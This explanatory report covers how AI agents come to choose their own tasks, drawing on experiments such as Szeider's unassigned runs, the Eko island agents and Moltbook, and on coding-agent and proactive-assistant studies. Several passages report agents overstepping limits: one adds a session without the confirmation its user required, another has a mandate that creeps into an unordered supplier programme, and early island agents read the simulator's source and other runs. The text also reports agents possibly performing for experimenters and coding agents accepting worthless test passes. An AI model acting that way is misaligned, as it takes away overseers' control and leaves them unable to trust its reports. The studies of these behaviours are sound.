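A large language model can write new goals, so an agent built on one does not need a stored list of them. Typically, the agent's instructions contain a standing mandate, such as "watch the filling line and get developing faults repaired". Every ten minutes, or after an event such as a new sensor alarm, the software gives the model the latest readings and relevant notes from the agent's memory, including earlier faults and suggestions the manager turned down. The model proposes several tasks, a filter removes those the agent should not carry out, and the agent acts on the rest. It then records the result in its memory and waits for the next trigger. Some products already start work in roughly this way.

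On one such occasion the model might propose replacing the bearing, comparing recent stoppages with glass deliveries, and ordering a complete spare motor. It can connect stoppages with deliveries, without anyone having listed deliveries as a topic in advance, because it has learned from text about many factories and faults. The filter might pass the comparison, which costs little and changes nothing, and refer the motor order to the manager for approval because it exceeds the agent's spending limit.

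Voyager, a program that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, took a similar approach in the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 proposed one task after another, based on what the game character was carrying and what it had already completed. But the researchers' prompt gave GPT-4 the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

The designer of a language-model agent thus supplies much less detail but still provides the mandate, the triggers, the tools and the filter. The model's training also affects which tasks it proposes and which it rates as worthwhile, in ways that no designer has fully specified. The filter needs particular care because, if the same model proposes and approves tasks, a mistake in its reasoning can pass both stages. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) recommends enforcing limits on what the agent may observe and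 do to the outside world through fixed controls that the agent cannot bypass or learn to change. For example, a program can block every purchase above 500 euros, regardless of the reasons the model gives.

This kind of agent can move beyond its original mandate through its memory. Suppose the comparison shows that stoppages follow deliveries from one supplier, and the agent makes a note to look into the supplier. The next week it finds the note and starts inspecting deliveries. A month later it is scoring every supplier and drafting letters of complaint. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, yet the company now has a supplier-quality programme that nobody ordered. Ferreira would let an agent learn to do its work better but require explicit approval for any change in its authority. That rule would stop the letters if the mandate did not cover them, but not necessarily the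 inspections, which may use only permissions the agent already has.

### Conditions for proactive behaviour

Ferreira mainly addresses what he calls the activation problem, which is how an agent should decide whether anything needs doing now, before it decides what to do. His paper offers a theory and no experiments, but it precisely defines when an agent acts on its own initiative.

The definition depends on what counts as a command. An observation is a command only if it comes from somebody with authority over the agent, tells the agent to do something, and calls for action now. A phishing email that demands an urgent bank transfer is not a command, because the sender has no authority over the agent. A standing rule is not a command either, because somebody adopted it earlier. Ferreira says that such a rule authorises behaviour without commanding it.

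Behaviour is then proactive if

¬commanded(b) ∧ λ > ϑ ∧ b ∈ B

and it is governed proactive behaviour if, in addition,

b ∈ B^φ

Here b is the behaviour, B is everything the agent could do at that moment, and B^φ is the part of B that policy permits. Readiness, λ, is how much one of the agent's standing commitments needs attention now, and ϑ is the threshold that readiness has to pass. So an agent behaves proactively when nobody commanded the behaviour and the agent judged from its own assessment of the situation that a decision was due. Its proactivity is governed if it also stays within policy. An agent that orders a motor unasked and exceeds its spending limit is proactive but ungoverned.

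The bar rises when an action would be risky, the agent is uncertain, or it would be a bad time to interrupt someone, and it falls when waiting could do harm. Suppose a noisy bearing produces a readiness of 0.6. During the day the bar might be 0.5, so the agent would consider what to do. At three in the morning, when it would have to wake the manager, the bar might be 0.8, so the agent would keep monitoring. If the motor then began to overheat, the bar might drop to 0.3. Once readiness clears the bar, the agent must make a decision, but it may decide to wait. If the agent stays silent, the manager can't tell whether it decided to wait or never made a decision, so the agent's record should show which happened.

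Applying the same bar to every commitment at a given moment may be too simple. For example, the cost of waking the manager could also stop the agent from ordering a bearing online, which would disturb nobody. Ferreira acknowledges that the moving bar also creates a weakness, because a message that exaggerates a situation's urgency can lower the bar.

A thermostat switches on the heating at 19 degrees without being told to. Ferreira says that it does not meet the conditions for proactive behaviour because its threshold is fixed, it does not assess the situation, and its response is wired in. It would heat an empty house with the windows open. Its behaviour is triggered, rather than commanded or proactive. By the same reasoning, an agent can still be proactive if a timer only wakes it to look at the situation. If the timer directly starts the work, the behaviour is triggered.

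Even Ferreira's most developed example of proactive behaviour starts from a commitment that the agent holds on somebody else's behalf. An assistant overhears a colleague asking its user for a revised report by Friday and hears the user agree. It sees that Friday is full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline, but leaves the sending to the user. It does all this unasked because it has a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations. However many tasks such an agent finds for itself, Ferreira classes it as delegated because somebody can revoke its mandate.

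### Is it enough that nobody gave the order?

Suppose the plant's records show that the agent ordered a bearing at 3:10 a.m. and that nobody had told it to. The agent may have assigned itself the task, but the records are also consistent with several other explanations.

The manager may have configured the system a year earlier to order a bearing whenever vibration exceeds 5 mm/s. In that case he assigned the task, and the sensor reading only determined when the order was placed. Or a software fault may have repeated an old order, in which case nobody chose to place the new one.

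The agent may also have read an email in which a supplier urged all customers to replace their bearings immediately. The email is not a command under Ferreira's definition, because the supplier has no authority over the agent. If the agent took the warning seriously and had permission to buy parts, the purchase would qualify as governed proactive behaviour, even though the supplier picked the task. An agent that acts without an authorised command is therefore not necessarily acting on its own idea. Castelfranchi's double filter addresses this kind of influence.

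A command can also leave the choice of task open. If the manager types "find something useful to do tonight" and the agent decides to replace the bearing, he has taken the initiative and the agent has chosen the task. So the absence of a command is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to choose its own work.

Changing the circumstances would give better evidence, as when psychologists make a rat's food unattractive. The company could give the agent the same vibration reading when a spare bearing is already in the storeroom, or when the motor is due to be scrapped the next day. An agent following a fixed rule would order the bearing anyway, while one that had selected the task for a reason would do something else. The boundary is not sharp, because an engineer could write both exceptions into the rule. But the more unforeseen changes an agent responds to sensibly, the less plausible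 it is that somebody had settled the task beforehand.

An agent that passes this test has assigned itself a task, but whether it has also set itself an objective depends on why it wanted the task done. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes the goals of an intelligent system as a family tree, in which each derived task has a parent and the line leads back to original tasks that the system did not derive. Ordering the bearing was the agent's idea, but the agent derived that task from its mandate, so the objective was the company's.

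The supplier-quality programme is harder to classify. If the agent inspects deliveries to prevent stoppages, the programme is still a sub-goal. But suppose the agent's notes say only "continue supplier inspections" and the original reason has dropped out of its memory. The supplier improves and the stoppages end, but the inspections continue. In his 2011 list, Castelfranchi recognises that a system's means can become an end. The agent now works towards a result that nobody assigned and that serves no other goal, so in one sense it has a new objective, though it never chose one. Designers can make this less likely by storing the reason for each task with it and having the agent check whether the reason still holds. The technician's goals already work this way under Castelfranchi's definition of adoption, because she stops preparing for Friday's order when she learns that the manager no longer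 wants it.

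## What do AI agents do when nobody gives them an objective?

AI agents without an assigned objective usually find something to do, as long as software keeps prompting them to continue. In experiments they have designed algorithms, written about their own nature and invented ball games. It is hard to tell how much of this they chose, because every experimenter had to write some instructions, and even "do what you want" is an instruction to act.

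### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, with instructions that the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which the software used to start the next cycle. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied when asked. It could not run code or change anything outside its own memory.

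The runs fell into three patterns. In seven the agent carried out projects, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it reflected on its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
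| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent started by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find food. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied the method to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a second, negative scent to mark routes to avoid. It worked out the algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it worked through the steps itself and found four bugs.

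A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator. Instead, it began by reading its own notes, and it designed a new experiment to test whether it could at least predict the kind of action it would take. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus puzzle (is a ship with every plank replaced still the same ship?) to theories of consciousness.

What an agent did depended heavily on its model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider suspects that the models' training is responsible. But Szeider ran each model only three times and kept the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, close to zero. This makes repeated runs more alike. Low temperature cannot fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at zero and still did something different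 each time.

The agents also got more direction than "no task" suggests. Their instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. That answer gave the agent a good reason to study itself. The Opus agent concluded that limited time gives its activity meaning, but only after the operator had mentioned being mortal. The three models that wrote to the operator most often never produced a project. With only six models, this may be a coincidence, or agents absorbed in their own nature may have more to ask.

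### Familiar tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made choosing a task a separate step. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools for listing, reading and writing files. They instructed the agent to propose a task if the user had none. The agent then did the task and saved a summary for the next run.

The agent was good at solving the tasks it set itself, but the tasks were dull. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers or perfect numbers (those equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues conclude that the agent was following patterns in its training data.

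The agent also sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, so it proposed the same one in the next run. It explored its files only when the instructions encouraged this, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more original tasks, the agent proposed some in the next run, but it did not write the advice down, so the effect soon wore off.

In this experiment the person took the initiative and the agent chose the task, as when the plant manager types "find something useful to do tonight". The agent had little basis for its choice, because nobody needed a leap-year checker and nothing in its situation made one program more worth writing than another. Nachkov and colleagues point out that developers train such models to solve tasks and probably never to propose them, and expect suitable training to help. They describe their results without measuring them,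 and a larger model might have chosen better.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a far more capable model in a world that did not exist when the model was trained. Thirteen agents, all called Eko, each spent thirty hours alone on a copy of the same simulated island. They ran on Claude Opus 4.7 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

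The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring, and platforms of various heights, the tallest of which is the Spire. An agent received the position and shape of everything as text. It could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. Nobody told it what the objects were for. There was no score, and the agent had no built-in reward for novelty or learning progress of the kind earlier researchers used.

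Every hour, the software returned the island to its starting state and cleared the agent's session. Only the agent's files remained, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The agent could reuse a discovery only if it had written it down. Its instructions were to keep these files up to date, and it received a reminder five minutes before each reset.

The agents built towers, climbed, made pictures with the cubes and invented sports. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. When it lost the ring in the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. Another made a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. It checked its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating one, and built a sailboat to go with its anchor.

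Many of the agents' challenges included rules that only made the task harder. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another tried to put a cube on each of the eleven raised platforms in a single session. Cloos and colleagues count such rules as a sign of play, along with varied repetition, make-believe and doing things for their own sake. They make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

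In one episode, an agent was learning to juggle two blocks, and its program reported fifty successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw stayed in the air for about 2.6 seconds. It had been catching the blocks just after letting go of them. It cancelled the record, required each block to complete its flight, and managed ten proper rounds in 30.7 seconds. The agent had set this test itself and still rejected a worthless pass, which coding agents often accept on tests set by others. The researchers picked the episode as an example, so it doesn't show how often agents are this strict with themselves.

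### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent a goal and one hour on a fresh island. They compared the results with those of 13 newcomers, which used the same model but had empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
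| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent beat 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent has to know that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough. The researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, and the agent's average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on the other three goals did not change. The model was the same throughout, so the agent's skill at this task depended on those few lines in its files.

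The experienced agents had no advantage in building the tallest tower, perhaps because a newcomer can learn enough to do this within the hour. Their own notes also held some of them back. One had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. After the researchers deleted this false note, the agent built taller towers. Another had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other twelve agents had all noted how to jump onto one.

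In a third deletion, an agent lost its notes on throwing a block in mid-jump, which sends the block much higher. It then needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it got more objects there in total, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. The researchers did not know that their simulator allowed the mid-jump throw until the agents used it. Six of the thirteen agents had discovered it and tested the explanation. Because the agents in the three deletions were hand-picked, the results show that a note can make a large difference, but not how much notes matter on average.

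One newcomer made a similar discovery in the middle of an assigned task. It built two towers, wrongly assumed that was the limit, recorded the goal as met and went off to look around. It climbed up to fetch the rock as a "fun challenge" and later noticed a new cube. It worked out where the cube had come from, threw the rock several more times and went on to complete five towers.

### Did the agents assign themselves these activities?

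Nobody told any of the agents to juggle or build a sailboat, so in that sense they chose these tasks themselves. It is less clear that they took the initiative, because they frequently ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." One agent twice declared its session over, then announced that it would turn a platform into a "block garden". In hour 17, another wrote that it was resting on the edge of a galaxy it had built, and answered the next few messages with only a full stop.

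The hourly reset also kept the agents busy. Cloos and colleagues introduced it because agents without it became less active after a few hours and often sat idle. The experiment therefore shows what these agents do when software keeps prompting them to continue, but not that they would start anything if the prompts stopped.

The agents' instructions may also have influenced what they did. A file called SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. To test this, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, which said little more than where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

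This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not need a description of a curious character to find varied things to do. Still, five agents are a small sample, and a similar range of activities could hide differences in how long or how seriously they pursued each one. The agents also still had the automatic messages and the memory files. The knowledge file came with a template in which the agent was to label its hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. Cloos and colleagues stress that nobody prompted the agents to experiment. Having this template to fill in gives an agent a reason to do so, although it does not explain the bowling.

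Changing the model made a bigger difference. Five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full instructions, took up far fewer kinds of activity. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. A language model that searched the records for episodes of play still found an average of 15 per GPT-5.5 agent, compared with 22 per Kimi agent and 38 per Claude agent.

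These comparisons vary both the model and the coding assistant, because each model ran in its own company's assistant. They also complicate Szeider's finding. GPT-5 was one of the two models that always gave themselves a project when they had only a memory and an operator to write to, but its successor did rather little when given an island. The versions differ, but it seems unlikely that a model uses its freedom the same way in every setting.

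Agents that suspected they were in an experiment may also have done whatever they thought the experimenters wanted to see, and this is hard to rule out. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some read the island's source code, or found other runs and interacted with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Once isolated, agents could no longer see the folders, but they still received a message whenever they stopped, and they may have drawn conclusions about who was sending the messages.

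### Who starts the activity on Moltbook?

Moltbook is a forum, modelled on Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days of its launch in late January 2026, agents there appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign that the agents had developed aims of their own.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity people had started. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat will post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person who steps in to prompt it will disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

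CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between its posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The average gap is 4 hours for both, but the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.18 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Li classifies an agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1.0. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

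Li also looked for the first appearance of six widespread themes, including the religion and the manifestos. None of them began with a clearly regular account, and four showed strong signs of human involvement. A fifth, the habit of writing about "my human", echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's own instructions to agents. People had the means to interfere. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and a flaw in the site let anyone post as any agent.

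The percentages are rough, because Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against and 82% of the accounts had posted too little to classify. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li says in one place that human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners did. These claims conflict, so the shutdown does little to confirm the classification.

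Even a perfect version of this measure would show only who decided when to post. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts only when it has something to say, Li's method will count it as human-influenced because its rhythm is irregular. The method will also miss the influence of an owner who schedules an advertisement every four hours, because those posts are very regular.

So a regular rhythm doesn't show who chose the activity. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that when the heartbeat fires, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed, perhaps commenting, and perhaps writing a post. In their data, which cover 40 days and 1.3 million posts, the agents' behaviour shifted as soon as the platform changed a hard limit, and a redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per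 day. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step on the list. Almost 98% of the agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, which would be surprising if they were following their interests.

Owners also shape what agents do. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, which makes the agent more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as more independent, because they also draw on their earlier exchanges and on what they read while browsing, with little supervision of each post. Both descriptions can be true, since the owner decides whether the agent takes part and in what character, the platform sets what it does on each visit, and the agent chooses which post to answer and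 what to write.

### Tasks, objectives and goals of one's own

Most agents on Moltbook choose little more than the content of their next post, while the agents on the island and in Szeider's runs chose whole tasks, often long ones. The instructions for those agents worked like a very broad standing mandate. They didn't mention juggling or negative scents, which the agents chose themselves.

Whether any of the agents set a new objective depends on what somebody had already asked for, as it does in the bottling plant. If they were asked to be curious and explore, juggling was one way of doing that. The five agents that weren't described as curious are a better case, because they were asked only to continue doing whatever they wanted, which gave them no particular result to work toward. If one of those agents decides to build a taller tower than yesterday's and judges its hour by whether it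 succeeds, it has a small objective that nobody gave it.

The tower is not yet a work objective, because nobody wants it. When the technician decides to halve the plant's stoppages, she has to judge whether the goal is worth the spare parts, the overtime and her colleagues' patience. On the island, the work cost nothing and every mistake disappeared within the hour. The agents showed that they can come up with aims and apply strict standards to them, but they never had to decide which aim was worth spending somebody else's money on.

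The results also leave open whether these goals were the agents' own. Someone who thinks a machine's goals belong to its makers can attribute the curiosity to Anthropic's training, and the large differences between models fit that view. But people's interests also depend on their upbringing, so an origin in training doesn't settle whose goals they are. What the agents write about themselves doesn't settle it either. Szeider had all six models rate the same records for signs of conscious experience from 1 to 10, and the score for a single record could range from 1 to 9 depending on the model rating it.

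A more informative experiment would stop the automatic messages and let the agent decide when to wake up. Each hour awake could use up part of a budget the agent also needed for something else. If it still came back to beat its juggling record, it would have started the work without being told to and given something up to do it.

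## How much of their own work do AI agents choose today, and what are they permitted to start?

Most AI agents that people use at work choose their own methods and sub-goals, and some choose which task to suggest next. People still decide when an agent should look for work, what the work is for and, in most cases, whether to use the result. The developers of the leading models want people to keep making these decisions for now, although their agents sometimes do things that nobody permitted.

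### What starts a coding agent

Coding agents, which edit a program's files, run its tests and submit changes for review, are among the most widely used AI agents. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) classifies them by what triggers their work.

A reactive agent runs only when a developer asks it to. A scheduled agent also starts at a set time or after an event chosen in advance, such as a new bug report. It may rank or filter what it finds, but it does not learn when a particular developer wants to be notified. A situation-aware agent watches continuously, judges whether anything deserves the developer's attention, and adjusts to the developer's reactions.

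Such an agent may produce nothing all day and still make dozens of decisions, because staying silent is one of its four options. It can also notify the developer, ask her a question, or draft a piece of work. It chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a)] − C(a)

where E[U(a)] is how useful the outcome is likely to be to the developer and C(a) is the cost of interrupting her at that moment. This resembles Ferreira's moving bar for proactive behaviour, except that the agent also learns the preferences of each developer.

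Suppose an agent's warning would save a developer 20 minutes of rework. If she is between tasks, the interruption might take two minutes of her time, so the agent should speak up. If she is redesigning part of the program, the agent should wait, because recovering from an interruption to such work takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to research that Bui and Evangelopoulos cite.

The right choice can also change as evidence accumulates. In their main example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. At first the agent should stay silent, because its only evidence is a release note and the developer is dealing with an unrelated emergency. Later she starts changing the checkout page, the tests produce warnings about the old version, and a colleague confirms that the team will switch this week. The agent should now notify her and show her this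 evidence. If she asks it to handle such routine work, it can draft the change next time.

None of the five products that Bui and Evangelopoulos compared in May 2026 had reached this level. They classed Cursor's Background Agents as reactive, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines as scheduled. They found no public description of any of the five calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or deliberately staying silent, though a product may do more than its maker documents. Both researchers work at Google Labs, but they gave Jules the same rating as three of the other four products.

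Even a situation-aware agent would be unable to change the program by itself. None of its four options allows this, since the developer reviews any draft it writes. The agent chooses which task to propose, but the developer decides whether to accept it, and proposals are judged by how useful they are to her.

### Can an agent work out what a team is after?

Google has begun to test whether an agent can recognise the objective behind a set of small jobs. Teams don't always write such objectives down, so the researchers reconstructed them from 705 bugs that engineers had already fixed in Google's internal code. They assumed that engineers who fix several related bugs within a short time are usually pursuing one larger aim. For example, engineers might fix timeouts, broken settings and unreliable network tests to make their team's sandbox, an isolated area for running programs, more dependable.

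The agent explored the code and then suggested what needed attention. A correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions in 33% of cases after two rounds of exploration and in 57% after three. Google calls these results preliminary. Some of the agent's misses seem to have come from too little exploration, so whoever decides how much it explores also affects which problems it can raise.

An agent in this test gets credit only for finding an aim that engineers had already acted on. Noticing a serious weakness that nobody had ever fixed would count as a miss. The test therefore measures how well an agent can infer an existing objective, a skill it needs to work sensibly under a standing mandate, but it cannot show whether the agent would set a good new one.

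### Five decisions about unrequested help

Personal assistants involve a wider range of choices than coding agents because they may book, buy or send things. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides unrequested help into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Options | Example in the bottling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Part of the user's current task, or a separate task | While the technician repairs a pump, the agent finds its manual or starts on next month's inspection list |
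| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in the same working period, or after it | She needs the manual at once, but the inspection list can wait |
| Activation trigger | A request under way, an outside event, or the agent's own review | She asks about the pump, an alarm goes off, or the agent looks through old records |
| Processing timing | While the user is working, or while she is away | The agent analyses the records during her shift or overnight |
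| Intervention depth | Prepare material, suggest something, or carry it out | The agent collects prices, proposes an order, or places it |

The trigger determines who takes the initiative, and permission matters most for the depth. Trigger and depth can vary independently, as initiative and autonomy do in Weiss's four patterns.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses (the software around a model). They wrote ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, with three simulated users who differed in how much they would let the agent do on each task. The agent had to infer some unstated needs. Sometimes the problem had already resolved itself, and the correct response was to do nothing.

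| What the test measured | Claude Opus 5 | The other models |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting stated and unstated needs with good work (0 to 100) | 65.1 | Lower |
| Doing urgent work first and deferring competing work | 51.7% | Below 20% |
| Going as far as the user wanted and no further | 52.4% | 39% to 51% |

The last row is the most relevant to permission. If the three depths of intervention were equally common, guessing would be right about a third of the time, and most of these models did not do much better. Agents' scores for skill at the work correlated only weakly (0.34) with their scores for judging their limits. The main tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers turned it up to the highest setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score for the quality of its help rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its scores for trust levelled off.

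Two other AI models rated how much a user would trust each agent. Their ratings correlated with the quality of the work (0.70) but largely did not reflect overstepping. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore approve an agent because its work is correct, even when the agent had no permission to do it.

People were less forgiving in a separate study, in which 30 students and professionals who knew AI agents well judged written scenarios. In one scenario, a user has told an agent to get confirmation before it adds any review session for a language class. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and reports it afterward. The session doesn't clash with anything. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's limits to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 when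 an agent changed in the other direction.

The same people readily accepted unrequested work that did not disturb them. They accepted help that the agent prepared while the user was away in 97.8% of responses, even if it needed correcting the next morning. They accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing in only 26.7%. The participants only read about these agents, so the figures may not predict how people react after months with a real agent. But the results suggest that many users would welcome an agent that finds its own tasks overnight, as long as it leaves the last step to them.

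### What "leads" means on Anthropic's scale

AI companies give their own agents some of the most demanding work, including research on the next generation of AI. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this figure is for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Someone who leads a project normally decides its direction, so the figure could suggest that Claude sets the objectives for about a quarter of that work.

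The scale defines the word more narrowly. It comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI broke AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how much of each one current systems could take over. The middle column below follows its definitions, which describe how much of a task the AI does, so the last column is an interpretation of what each level implies about objectives.

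| Level | The AI's part in the task | Who sets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | A person |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional help, such as looking something up or polishing a report | A person |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A person |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | A person |
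| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | A person, through the request, while the AI chooses methods and sub-goals |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Not specified, but it could be the AI |

At level 4, Claude leads in that it does most of the work after somebody has asked for a result. According to Mint, Anthropic describes a level 5 system as one that could identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic found no work at this level in any area it measured. Even a level 5 agent might only be finding tasks that serve the company's existing objective of building better models.

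More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where a person directs the AI closely. The total also combines different kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing a model's training, from research, and the index could rise a long way through engineering alone. For example, Claude may lead the task of keeping a training run going and repairing the code when it fails, without deciding which experiment was worth running. Epoch AI tried to list decisions that need "taste" separately, such as whether to use a training method on a larger scale, because experts disagree about how well AI can make them. A separate figure for those decisions would be more useful than the overall share for understanding who sets objectives.

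Anthropic calculated the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as close direction by a person.

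In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. One outside assessment has already been done, but the public can check little of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

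OpenAI similarly announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and said that people still set the company's research priorities. This is also the company's own assessment. Both companies say their agents do more and more of the research after somebody has decided what to investigate, and neither claims that an agent decides what its research is for.

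### What developers allow

Ability explains only part of this division, since developers also write rules about what their models may start. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude take different approaches to goals that nobody assigned.

OpenAI's models may pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and from the Model Spec. They may not adopt other goals as ends in themselves, such as avoiding shutdown, accumulating resources, or enforcing laws or morality. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to care about the problems it works on, but Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It may disagree with an instruction, say so, or refuse to take part.

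If the bottling plant's agent thought the company should halve its stoppages, it could propose that target under either set of rules when doing so was relevant to its work, but it could not start a plant-wide programme outside its mandate.

The Model Spec is more specific about scope. Before an agent does something with real consequences, it should have an agreed scope that settles which sub-goals it may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. The agreement can be implicit in the context, but it should include a time or condition at which the agent must stop or ask for an extension. This limit would help if an agent's inspection of one supplier gradually grew into a permanent programme, because somebody would regularly have to decide whether it should continue.

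Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This covers cases that nobody thought to mention, but Claude has to guess correctly what those people would prohibit. Tests by Oh and colleagues suggest that current agents often misjudge how far a user wants them to go.

Both companies also try to prevent agents from asking questions too often. OpenAI's models should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking. Anthropic notes that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude can therefore send a question and carry on with other parts of the work, or make a choice that is easy to see and reverse. It should pause much more readily just before a destructive action, such as deleting files.

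It is risky for an agent to infer what a user has allowed from what she would probably want. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that estimates the user's wishes from her behaviour but looks up its permissions in a separate record, which lists what it may do, to what, for which purpose and until when. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter the record. If the technician has approved ten orders for bearings in a row, the agent may reasonably predict that she will approve the eleventh, but it still has to ask her.

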